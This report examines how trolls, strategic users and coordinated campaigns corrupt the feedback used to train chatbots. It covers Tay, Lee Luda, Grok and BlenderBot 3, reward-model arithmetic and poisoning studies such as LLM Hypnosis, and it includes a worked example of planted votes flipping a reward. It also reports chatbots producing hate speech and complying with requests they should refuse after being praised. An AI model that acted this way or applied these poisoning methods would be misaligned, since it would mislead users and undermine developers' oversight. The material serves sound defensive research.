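# Trolls, strategic users and coordinated campaigns in the feedback that trains deployed chatbots

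## How user feedback reaches a chatbot and where bad faith enters

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Before release, the developer trains the model further, largely on examples and judgements from paid annotators, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. After release, millions of people use the chatbot, and some of them judge its replies too. They click thumbs up or down, pick the better of two answers, or tell the chatbot that it got something wrong. Deployment feedback means any such signal from ordinary users about a chatbot's replies.

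User feedback is useful to developers because users notice faults that a model does not find unaided. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models rewrite each faulty reply, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when it saw it and 70% when it did not. For the smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because another model graded the rewrites and agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. In a second run, which used replies with deliberately planted errors, the grading was much more reliable and feedback again improved the rewrites.

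Any user can submit feedback, including those acting in bad faith. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes user feedback as sparse, binary and "occasionally adversarial". Three years earlier, Meta researchers had put a research chatbot on a public website to learn from its visitors. Their paper, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), also warned about hostile users and cited Microsoft's Tay as the example of what they can do.

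### What users send

The simplest way for users to give feedback on a chatbot's reply is to press a button under it, which can be a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, in Meta's apps, a heart. The developer gets one bit of information about that reply and no reason for the rating.

In a pairwise vote, the user sees two recipes side by side and picks one. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models, collects votes this way. The vote is only a comparison, so the losing recipe may still be good. Some products also let users write a comment ("You never say when to add the eggs"). Writing one takes more effort than voting and gives the developer more information.

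Users give much of their feedback by typing it into the conversation rather than pressing a button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort such messages into praise ("Great job!") and four kinds of dissatisfaction. A user who asked for a carbonara recipe might write "that's wrong", add a correction ("it should be vegan"), rephrase the request, or ask for quantities that the recipe left out. In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. For button feedback, by comparison, Han and colleagues put the share of Meta AI messages that receive a heart at about 0.1%.

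Users give feedback in words more often than in clicks, but the words have to be interpreted first. When Liu and colleagues had a small OpenAI model look for feedback in the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback messages. In the Chatbot Arena logs, many of the users who praised a reply were trying to jailbreak the model (get it to break its safety rules) and were encouraging it to keep going. In these cases, a developer who counted "Great job!" as a sign of quality would be rewarding a harmful reply.

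Companies also log behaviour, such as whether the user keeps chatting. They often process it with the same systems they use for users' opinions of replies, though it isn't itself an opinion. A user who knows about the logging can produce the behaviour on purpose.

### From one click to a changed model

Han and colleagues documented nearly the whole route that user feedback takes to reach Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, so a heart reaction there is the easiest rating to trace.

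Users can react to a reply by holding a finger on it and picking the heart. For training, Meta pairs the reaction with the reply and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labels the example 1. It labels replies without a heart 0, so not reacting counts as very weak negative feedback.

The Meta team tried the usual next step, filtering the data. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so training on hearts tends to make a model refuse less. The team used a small safety classifier to remove examples that encouraged this, but it helped only marginally. They then left the data largely unfiltered, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety score later in training. The classifier was designed to detect unsafe content, so it would not have caught a dishonest rating of a harmless reply.

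The training set held a million conversations, and the team raised the proportion of hearts in it to 10%, a hundred times their share of real traffic. Hearts are so rare that there is little alternative, but oversampling them amplifies a heart given as a joke as much as a sincere one.

From these examples Meta trained a reward model: a model trained on feedback to predict how good people will find a reply. In this case it was a fairly small language model that outputs the probability of a heart. Pairwise votes need slightly different arithmetic, and the usual choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the chance that a voter prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the scores:

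P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each vote is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the voter's actual choice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, although its votes come from trained annotators.

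Under this formula, a vote has more effect when the reward model gave it a lower probability. Suppose the model scores A 2 points above B. Another vote for A, which the model rated as likely, widens the gap with a force of 0.12. A vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.88, more than seven times as much. This is useful when the reward model is mistaken, but it also means that on a pair where one answer is clearly better, a false vote has more effect than an honest one. The formula doesn't include who voted or why.

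The next step, preference tuning, adjusts the language model so that replies people rated well become more likely. In Meta's version, the chatbot writes four candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training moves the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Of the three training objectives, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the team tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which directly shifts probability from the rejected reply to the chosen one.

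A thumbs-up makes similar replies slightly more likely for all users. It does not store the reply itself for reuse. The reward model determines which replies count as similar, sometimes with odd results. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to give one at the end of a pleasant chat. With more weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who were not leaving. No user had asked for this change, but a group that always rewarded replies with a shared feature could presumably cause a similar one on purpose.

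Before a general release, companies usually try the new model on a random sample of users. Meta's two versions drew 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar trial for ChatGPT, which measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Companies therefore use feedback both to train a model and to help decide whether to release it. Bad faith can enter at either point, though a group could sway the trial only if enough of its accounts landed in the sample.

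### Four users and one thumbs-down

A helper is a user who gives feedback in good faith. A troll gives feedback they know to be wrong, to spoil the model or for amusement. A strategic user misreports a real preference to make the outcome they want more likely, and would report it truthfully if that worked as well. In a coordinated campaign, also called brigading, many accounts give feedback toward an agreed goal. Agreement and numbers define a campaign, so its members may be lying or sincere. An honest outlier is a helper whose sincere preferences differ from those of most users.

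| | Intent | What they know or need to know | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll | Damage or amusement | That the rating is wrong | Usually one |
| Strategic user | Replies closer to their own taste | Their true preference, and roughly how ratings add up | Usually one |
| Coordinated campaign | Whatever the group agreed | The common target | Many, perhaps with few people behind them |
| Honest outlier | To report their own view | Only that view | One |

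Suppose the carbonara recipe is correct and clear but gets a thumbs-down. A troll may have clicked it because the recipe was good. A strategic user may have thought the recipe was decent but rated it as useless to get the chatbot to suggest meatless dishes first. The rating may have come from one of three hundred members of a group that has agreed to vote down every recipe with meat in it. Or the user could be a vegan who forgot to say so and found the answer no help. All four users leave the same record, which consists of the conversation, the reply and the thumbs-down.

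A per-example filter, which keeps or drops each rating based on that rating alone, cannot tell these ratings apart. A per-user filter, which also uses the same user's other ratings, has a fair chance of catching the troll, who may have voted down forty correct answers about train times. It will have more difficulty telling the strategic user from the vegan, because their histories could look much the same. The campaign may show up only when someone compares accounts.

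A filter that drops whatever most people would not endorse will remove feedback from many honest users, not all of them outliers in any strong sense. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each complaint in their real conversations ought to apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% met that test. A human annotator checked 165 of these verdicts and agreed with 86% of them, so the figure is probably not far off. About half of the complaints therefore made sense for the person complaining but would have been a poor rule for everybody else.

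### What the companies disclose

Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* reports that all six companies in a study of privacy policies train on users' conversations by default. Sending feedback can also allow training that would otherwise be ruled out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* states that content in its Gemini Notebook research tool does not directly train the company's foundation models unless the user sends feedback.

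OpenAI is fairly open about how user ratings enter training. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to that model in about a year. The only data preparation it mentions in these documents is reducing personal information. It discloses nothing in them about finding or removing ratings given in bad faith.

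Anthropic, Google and xAI disclose less. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that a thumbs click lets it store the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it. Google says in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the attached questions and answers that trained staff review feedback to address problems users raise, and that it uses feedback to develop its machine-learning technologies. It does not mention checking whether users meant what they sent. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lists feedback in its European privacy addendum among the data it uses to train its models and the data it processes to keep its service secure. The security purpose could in principle cover abuse of the ratings. None of the three companies gives a training schedule for this feedback or describes a filter for bad faith.

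Meta has published the most on this process. Nie and colleagues report 15 versions of the model behind its chatbot characters, eight of them released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Their pipeline screens conversations for privacy and safety, reduces near-duplicates and caps each character's share of the sample at 3%. That cap might weaken a campaign centered on one character, but they list no cap per user. They found signals from users noisy "despite extensive filtering" and ended up using them only to help rank candidate replies, while the main reward came from trained annotators.

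Cursor, a code editor with its own model, Composer, has the fastest published feedback cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward comes from the model's code edits. Cursor also counts dissatisfied follow-up messages, but uses the count to evaluate new versions in trials with users. In one trial, these messages fell by 3.13%. Automated tests check each version for regressions before release, but Jackson and colleagues do not discuss dishonest users, and five hours leaves little time for a person to investigate a suspicious burst of responses.

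Privacy protections also make it harder to filter feedback by user. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback, and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. These protections are sensible, but they remove much of the information a per-user filter needs to detect that two ratings came from the same person. Either company could run its checks before cutting the link, or replace the user's identity with an anonymous number, but neither discloses whether it does.

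A company that says nothing about a filter may still have one, and it has an obvious motive for not explaining its defences to the people it wants to keep out. But the silence is part of a wider decline in disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI developers on disclosure, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least.

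## What bad-faith users have done, from Tay to BlenderBot 3 and after

Companies disclose so little about bad-faith feedback that most of the public evidence comes from a few embarrassing incidents and one large data release. Users were often hostile in these incidents, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot learned anything from their hostility. The data release, from Meta's BlenderBot 3, allows a more direct check on users' ratings, because Meta paid outsiders to judge some of the same replies.

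### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company designed it to talk like a 19-year-old American girl and to learn from the people who tweeted at it. Its intended audience was 18- to 24-year-olds, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, about 100 times a minute.

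Many of Tay's offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function. A user gave Tay a sentence, and Tay posted it under its own name. Copying a sentence this way doesn't require any learning, and it doesn't change how the bot responds to the next user. It is still unclear whether Microsoft's engineers built the function or Tay learned the behavior from conversations.

Other offensive tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up". Tay could have based that reply on the text Microsoft trained it on before launch, on the earlier messages in that conversation, or on the same claim tweeted at it by other users earlier in the day, which it had stored. Only in the last case would one user's input have changed the reply a stranger got, which is the kind of learning that matters for deployment feedback.

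PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay added the phrases it repeated to its own vocabulary. That may be right, but showing it would require finding a phrase that Tay never used unprompted in the morning, that a group of users fed to it at noon, and that it later used unprompted with people outside the group. The surviving tweets are a poor record for this because Microsoft began deleting offensive ones the same day. Reporters also suspected that staff were editing some of Tay's tweets, because it gave several near-identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

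In an apology on 25 March, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability, as The Next Web (2016) noted. Removing the repeat function would have solved much of the problem if that was the vulnerability, but if Tay was storing and reusing users' phrases, Microsoft would have needed to screen everything Tay learned from.

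The apology also leaves open how many people took part and in what sense they coordinated. They may have agreed on a plan beforehand, but Tay replied in public, so anyone who saw a trick work could copy it, and many people copying one another would look much like a campaign. Such copying is probably less common with thumbs-down ratings on private chats, because nobody can see whether a rating worked.

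Microsoft had expected some abuse. It had built filters, tested Tay on a small group of users and prepared canned answers on certain sensitive topics. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident, but its users' good behaviour was evidently a poor guide to how Tay's users would behave.

Tay, the standard example of users corrupting a chatbot, is a weak example of corruption through ratings. Its attackers used typed messages, and the best-documented part of the attack involved no learning.

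### Lee Luda and the request for Grok

The chatbot Lee Luda superficially resembles Tay. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The Korea Times (2021) reported more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. Some users sent the bot sexual messages, and the bot made hateful remarks about minorities and disabled people. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) described Luda as "subjected to sexual harassment and taught hate speech".

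Scatter Lab denied that its chatbot Luda had learned anything from users while the service was running. It said the offensive language came from the original training data, which consisted of private messages between couples on the KakaoTalk app. If so, hostile users exposed a fault that was already there. This is fairly credible because the company was blaming its own data. The company apologised and suspended the service in January 2021. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the case set off a debate about whether the company or the people who misused the bot were to blame. Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, blamed the company for not taking precautions before launch.

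In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns xAI and the social network X, asked X users to post "divisive facts" for training xAI's chatbot, Grok. He meant things that were politically incorrect but true. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) found many false claims among the replies, including that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. In *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025), Axios also reported Holocaust denial among them. xAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and neither report shows that the company trained on any of the replies.

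Some of the contributors who posted about vaccine deaths presumably believed what they wrote, and so were not trolls. A test of sincerity would let their claims through, but a fact-check would remove them along with the trolls' claims.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The replies to Musk's request were an obvious possible cause, but according to JNS, xAI blamed a software update that made Grok mirror extremist posts for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that old code had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". On this account, other people's posts influenced Grok as it wrote its replies, and xAI could fix the problem by removing the code, without retraining the model. The experts Czopek consulted thought Grok's training and source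 material had probably contributed too. xAI had also just instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. With so many possible causes, the episode can't be used to measure the effect of what users did.

### How hostile users rated BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 gives much better evidence. Meta opened it to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, all from users who had agreed to share them. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on any reply, and a thumbs-down brought up a list of reasons. About 31% of users rated at least one reply. Between them they rated 4% to 5% of the bot's replies, a high rate compared with the hearts on Meta AI, and likes and dislikes were almost equally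 common.

Xu and colleagues used the website's existing safety classifier, which flags offensive or unsafe messages, to separate hostile conversations from ordinary ones. If it flagged more than 5% of the messages in a conversation, they called the conversation adversarial. This gave 60,128 adversarial conversations, about 26% of the total, and 167,509 standard ones.

Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the users' and the bot's messages as good or bad, with three workers per message and a majority vote. They rated 75.4% of users' messages good in standard conversations, but only 45.5% in adversarial ones. They also found 4.8% of users' messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 23% in adversarial ones, so the split reflects a real difference in how people talked.

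It shows much less difference in their ratings. The table gives the share of replies that the crowdworkers called good, grouped by what the user had clicked.

| User's rating of the reply | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
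| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

In the adversarial conversations, crowdworkers called liked replies good 4.3 points more often than unrated ones. If everyone in those conversations had rated at random, the crowdworkers would have called liked, disliked and unrated replies good about equally often, at around 76.6%. If everyone had deliberately rated in reverse, liked replies would have come out worst.

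On its own, that gap is weak evidence. The averages imply that only about 550 of the 2,965 liked replies that crowdworkers checked came from adversarial conversations, so the margin of error is nearly 4 points. The thumbs-down ratings are much stronger evidence. When users in adversarial conversations marked a reply as off topic, crowdworkers called it good 41 points less often than an unrated reply, compared with 46 points less often in standard conversations. For replies marked nonsensical, the difference was 28 points in adversarial conversations and 30 in standard ones. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that much of the feedback from hostile conversations may be genuine, and mostly dishonest raters seem unlikely to have produced those numbers.

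It is also psychologically plausible. Someone who swears at a chatbot because it keeps changing the subject has good reason to mark its reply as off topic. Others may insult the bot to see what it does, then rate its response honestly.

Still, the ratings from adversarial conversations are worse in some respects. Crowdworkers called 19.1% of the liked replies there bad, against 8.3% in standard conversations. This is partly because the bot gave more bad replies in adversarial conversations, but likes also separated good replies from bad ones less well there. Complaints that a reply was inappropriate were less informative too. The share of good replies was 27 points lower among replies with this complaint in adversarial conversations, and 41 points lower in standard ones. Some hostile users may have clicked it as a joke or had an unusual idea of what is inappropriate, but we can't tell which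 from these figures.

Hostile users also rated less often. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's replies but only about 19% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes. A developer who discarded every rating from an adversarial conversation would lose about a fifth of all ratings, including many that agree with outside judges.

The crowdworkers' verdicts can also be wrong. They rated as good more than half of the replies that users in standard conversations had marked as nonsensical. Most of those users were presumably helpers. They had read the whole conversation as participants and may have noticed contradictions that the crowdworkers missed, or they may have had higher standards. A user can therefore disagree with outside raters about half the time on such complaints without acting in bad faith. Any filter that treats disagreement as a sign of trolling, including the one Xu and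 colleagues used when they trained reward models on these ratings, can flag helpers as trolls.

### What the 5% cut-off cannot show

Xu and colleagues describe their split as "relatively arbitrary", and the size of the adversarial group depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 2% of messages flagged as offensive, 94,513 of BlenderBot 3's conversations (42%) count as adversarial. With a cut-off of 1%, 106,908 (47%) do.

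The 5% cut-off is also stricter for short conversations. A single flagged message passes it in a conversation of 19 messages or fewer, but a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, needs two. At the 1% cut-off, one flag is enough in any conversation shorter than 100 messages, so longer conversations have more chances to be classed as adversarial. Adversarial conversations averaged 31 messages at that cut-off, and standard ones fewer than 16. Some of the conversations added at 1% probably came from people who chatted for a long time and swore once.

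The finding about honest ratings still holds after these changes. At the 1% cut-off, crowdworkers called 86.0% of liked replies in adversarial conversations good, compared with 78.4% of unrated ones. This 7.6-point gap comes from a larger sample and is too big to put down to chance. It is slightly larger than the 6-point gap in standard conversations. But the broader group includes many people who were hardly hostile, so the result is less informative about those who were.

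The classifier itself made many mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested how well it found unsafe messages, using a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored 51 on messages from the BlenderBot 3 website and between 80 and 94 on four older test sets. The website score is low partly because Meta had already used the classifier to replace the bot's unsafe replies, so the only ones that reached users were those it had missed. Even so, many conversations are probably in the wrong group. The rule also counts flagged messages across the whole conversation, so the bot's own offensive replies could presumably put a polite user in the adversarial group.

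A more basic limitation is that the classification is based on what people type, not how they rate replies. A troll who chats politely about films and marks every good reply as nonsense would count as a standard user, as would a campaign member told to avoid attention. The 26% is therefore not an estimate of the share of users who gave dishonest feedback, which could be higher or lower. To estimate that share, a researcher would have to track individual users' ratings across many replies. The table compares groups of conversations, so a few committed trolls could go unnoticed in either column among many more honest raters.

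The rate of hostility also reflects the circumstances of the launch. The small number of users Meta recruited through advertisements before the release had far fewer adversarial conversations. After the news coverage and the first viral posts, many people came to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues also point to LIGHT, a role-playing game with a chatbot in which users scored points for staying in character and mostly behaved well. They think the website's design and the public mood around a launch greatly affect the amount of abuse, independently of the model's quality. People who use a commercial assistant for work would probably abuse it less, though Meta's data can't confirm this.

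### Users who reward harmful replies

Some sincere feedback is harmful. Someone who asks a chatbot for something dangerous and gets it may be pleased and praise the response. Training on that praise makes the chatbot more likely to help the next person who asks.

Liu and colleagues looked for this in the public Chatbot Arena logs, where they found the jailbreakers' praise, and in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. From each collection they took 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read through them, they saw that users tended to praise the model when it went along with a request it should have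 turned down.

Liu and colleagues give no count of such cases, and the difference in toxicity is small, so their study shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who later argued that Liu and colleagues had undervalued user feedback, used only complaints in their experiments, so their results don't show whether it is safe to reward a model for being praised.

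Jailbreakers' praise also fits poorly with the usual idea of a malicious rater. A user who writes "great, keep going" to a model that has started to give forbidden instructions is probably trying to influence the next reply, and may not be thinking about future training. The praise could be sincere or could be flattery meant to get more out of the model.

Complaints can mislead a developer too. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, built a reward model entirely from WildChat conversations. They had a language model sort each user's next message by how satisfied the user seemed with the previous reply. In a first sample of 10,000, about 17% of the messages were complaints and only 1% were praise. Checking examples by hand, they found users complaining about correct refusals, so they had the language model recheck the complaints and pick out those where the chatbot had been right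 to refuse. This changed about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000, or 0.3%.

To test the correction, Peng and colleagues trained another version of the reward model without it. They compared the two on pairs of replies to dangerous requests, where the right answer was to refuse. The corrected model scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of pairs, and the uncorrected model in 28.5%. On harmless requests, where the right answer was to help, the corrected model was right 72.0% of the time and the uncorrected model 97.0%. The uncorrected model had apparently learned to score the helpful answer higher almost regardless of the request.

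The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Peng and colleagues also trained a version that lacked both this correction and a separate step for finding hidden praise, and it scored 39.7% on the dangerous requests. That is better than the version that lacked only the correction, which is odd if each step helps on its own. Scores on this test seem to change a lot when the training data change a little. A language model also judged which refusals were right, so some of the 572 complaints may have come from people with reasonable requests. But the result is worrying even if it is only roughly right, because nobody in WildChat needed to organise or lie to produce it.

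These findings can be reconciled with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in either collection and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among other replies. Most complaints are therefore about something other than refusals. But the few that concern refusals all push the model in the same direction on the same kind of request, and there may be little other feedback on those requests to balance them.

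Users show a similar dislike of refusals when they vote between two replies. Pasch (2025) analysed around 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and found that replies refusing on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for other replies. Kireyev (2026) cites this result in *RAW* but points out that the analysis makes no causal adjustment. Models refuse some kinds of prompt much more than others, and people who write those prompts may vote differently anyway.

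A user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), suggests that feedback can mislead developers even when the voters aren't malicious. Participants judged chatbots' answers to various requests. How the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the answers, while whether the person asking had good or bad intentions accounted for only 0.04%. If ordinary users judge the same way, a developer can't expect their ratings to distinguish refusals that protected someone from those that were needlessly cautious.

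Kireyev's own study measured whether users sent another message after a chatbot refused a request. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers another that is nearly identical. Kireyev compared such cases among prompts that carried at least some risk. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log set with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In those seven cases, a company that used continued chatting as a sign of satisfaction would train its model to refuse less, even if no user rated a reply.

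The same signal can also mislead in the opposite direction. On the riskier prompts, GPT-3.5 users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too imprecise to be sure the effect was real. Kireyev traced the apparent effect to persistent users retrying the request the model had just refused. A system that only counted messages would have recorded these users as satisfied.

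## How much bad feedback it takes to change a model

Peng and colleagues' result on refusals came from changing only 0.3% of the labels, which gives some reason to doubt that a large user base protects a model from dishonest ratings. Developers often assume that it does, because a few hundred dishonest ratings should disappear in the average if millions of people rate replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons why learning from users has seemed low-risk.

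How much bad feedback it takes to change a model depends on how the bad ratings are spread. Many wrong ratings scattered across all sorts of questions can lower the model's overall quality, which is diffuse damage. Damage is targeted when a few ratings that all push the same way change one behaviour without affecting the others. Ratings planted to cause targeted damage are called poisoned feedback.

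### Two hundred votes in a million

Suppose a chatbot collects 1,000,000 pairwise votes, and only 50 honest votes are about whether to soak salt cod before cooking it. Of those 50, 45 favor the correct answer (soak it) and 5 favor the wrong one. A group then plants 200 votes for the wrong answer. The planted votes are 0.02% of all the votes, but 80% of the 250 votes on salt cod.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits the votes on a single pair of answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for one answer to votes for the other. The 999,750 votes on other pairs don't enter into the calculation. With only the honest votes, the correct answer leads by ln(45/5), or 2.2. Adding the planted votes changes the gap to ln(45/205), or −1.5, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

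If honest votes on salt cod kept splitting nine to one, it would take 250 of them to tie with the 200 planted votes. A user base ten times as large would supply about 500, and the correct answer would lead again, though by 0.6 instead of 2.2. A larger user base therefore dilutes the planted votes if the new users rate the same question and the group doesn't grow too. If the group had scattered its 200 votes at random, they would have landed on about 200 different questions and changed almost nothing.

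This calculation treats salt cod as a separate question, but a real reward model is a neural network, which applies what it learns from one question to others. Honest votes on other fish recipes might move the model back towards the correct answer on salt cod, or the planted votes might also affect its judgments of those recipes. Measuring either effect requires experiments.

### Scattered wrong ratings

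Reward models tolerate a lot of random error, as the same formula shows. If one answer in a pair leads by 2, swapping a random 10% of the votes reduces the fitted lead to about 1.4, and swapping 30% reduces it to about 0.6. The better answer stays ahead until half the votes are swapped.

Reward models can perform almost as well after some of their training labels are flipped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models of several sizes performed about as well as before until the researchers flipped 30–40% of the labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels in a public dataset from Anthropic lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies shrank sooner than accuracy did. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap in one model, and swapping 33% halved it in a larger one. A developer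 who checked only accuracy could miss this. The damaged models also relied more on length, and with half the labels swapped they tended to give longer replies higher scores.

Random labels do less harm than swapped ones, since some of them are right by luck. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a score of 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 25% of the labels randomised, and 0.757 with 50%. With every label random, the score was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Safety scores fell less than reasoning scores.

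Methods that skip the separate reward model seem more easily harmed by bad feedback. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a related method called SimPO lost accuracy rapidly as the share of flipped preferences rose. The chance of a flip in that experiment depended on the replies, which may partly explain the loss, because errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out as random ones do. Trolls who pick out the best answers to vote down would produce patterned errors too.

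Theory also suggests that small amounts of scattered bad data matter little. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that if training responds smoothly to bad data, the loss of quality generally grows with the square of the bad share. A tenth as much bad data then does a hundredth of the damage. In the language models they trained, the loss of quality grew as a different power of the share, one that changed with model size and length of training. These models also learned from corrupted text rather than ratings, so the theory is only a loose guide to feedback.

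Scattered trolling on the scale of BlenderBot 3's hostile conversations would probably cost a reward model little.

### The LLM Hypnosis experiment

Hillel and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do targeted damage to a model with only the powers of an ordinary user. The attacker could write prompts and rate replies, but could not write replies or change the training data directly. The attacker wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to make a false claim, and gave those replies good ratings.

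The researchers mainly tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and checked the results on another model of about the same size. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 200 were planted and 1,800 came from a public preference dataset, which stood in for everyone else's feedback. For most tests, they used KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

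One target was an invented African animal called a wag. After training, the researchers had the model choose between a statement that treated the wag as real and one that denied it. The untouched model chose the false statement 5% of the time. The attacked model chose it 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version brought the model to about chance, and only the stronger version made it favour the false statement.

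The attack also worked on false financial news, where it raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 80.7%. The starting rate was high because small models often make mistakes on such questions. On this topic, the researchers varied the numbers of planted and ordinary examples separately and found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

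Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary examples don't counteract the false headline because they are mostly about other things. That is plausible, and it limits what the experiment shows about dilution. In terms of the salt cod example, they tested a question on which no honest user had voted. Unrelated feedback did little to dilute the planted ratings, but they did not measure how many honest ratings on the same topic it would take to cancel them.

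### Where the attack was weak

The attack on facts had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. When the researchers asked open questions about the wag or the financial news, the model gave its original answers, even after they had planted 2,000 of the 5,000 examples. When they planted 5,000 out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the false content. This test is more realistic because people mostly ask chatbots open questions.

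Some of the difference may come from the training settings rather than the type of question. For the open-ended tests, the researchers trained the model with adjustments a fifth as large and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep it from collapsing.

The exception was insecure code, where only 200 planted examples led the model to switch off a standard security check in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, a campaign would probably find it easier to make a chatbot ruder or more careless than to get it to describe an invented animal.

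The results under DPO were also much weaker. The model chose the false statement about 11% of the time in the two-way test and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the results under KTO, but that is hard to reconcile with the KTO figures of 51% and 65%.

The researchers tried the prompting step on GPT-5 but did not run the full attack on any commercial system. GPT-5 produced the planted reply 43% of the time, so that step may well carry over to stronger models. The planted ratings would still have to get through whatever filtering, sampling and safety training the company uses.

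### Numbers and shares

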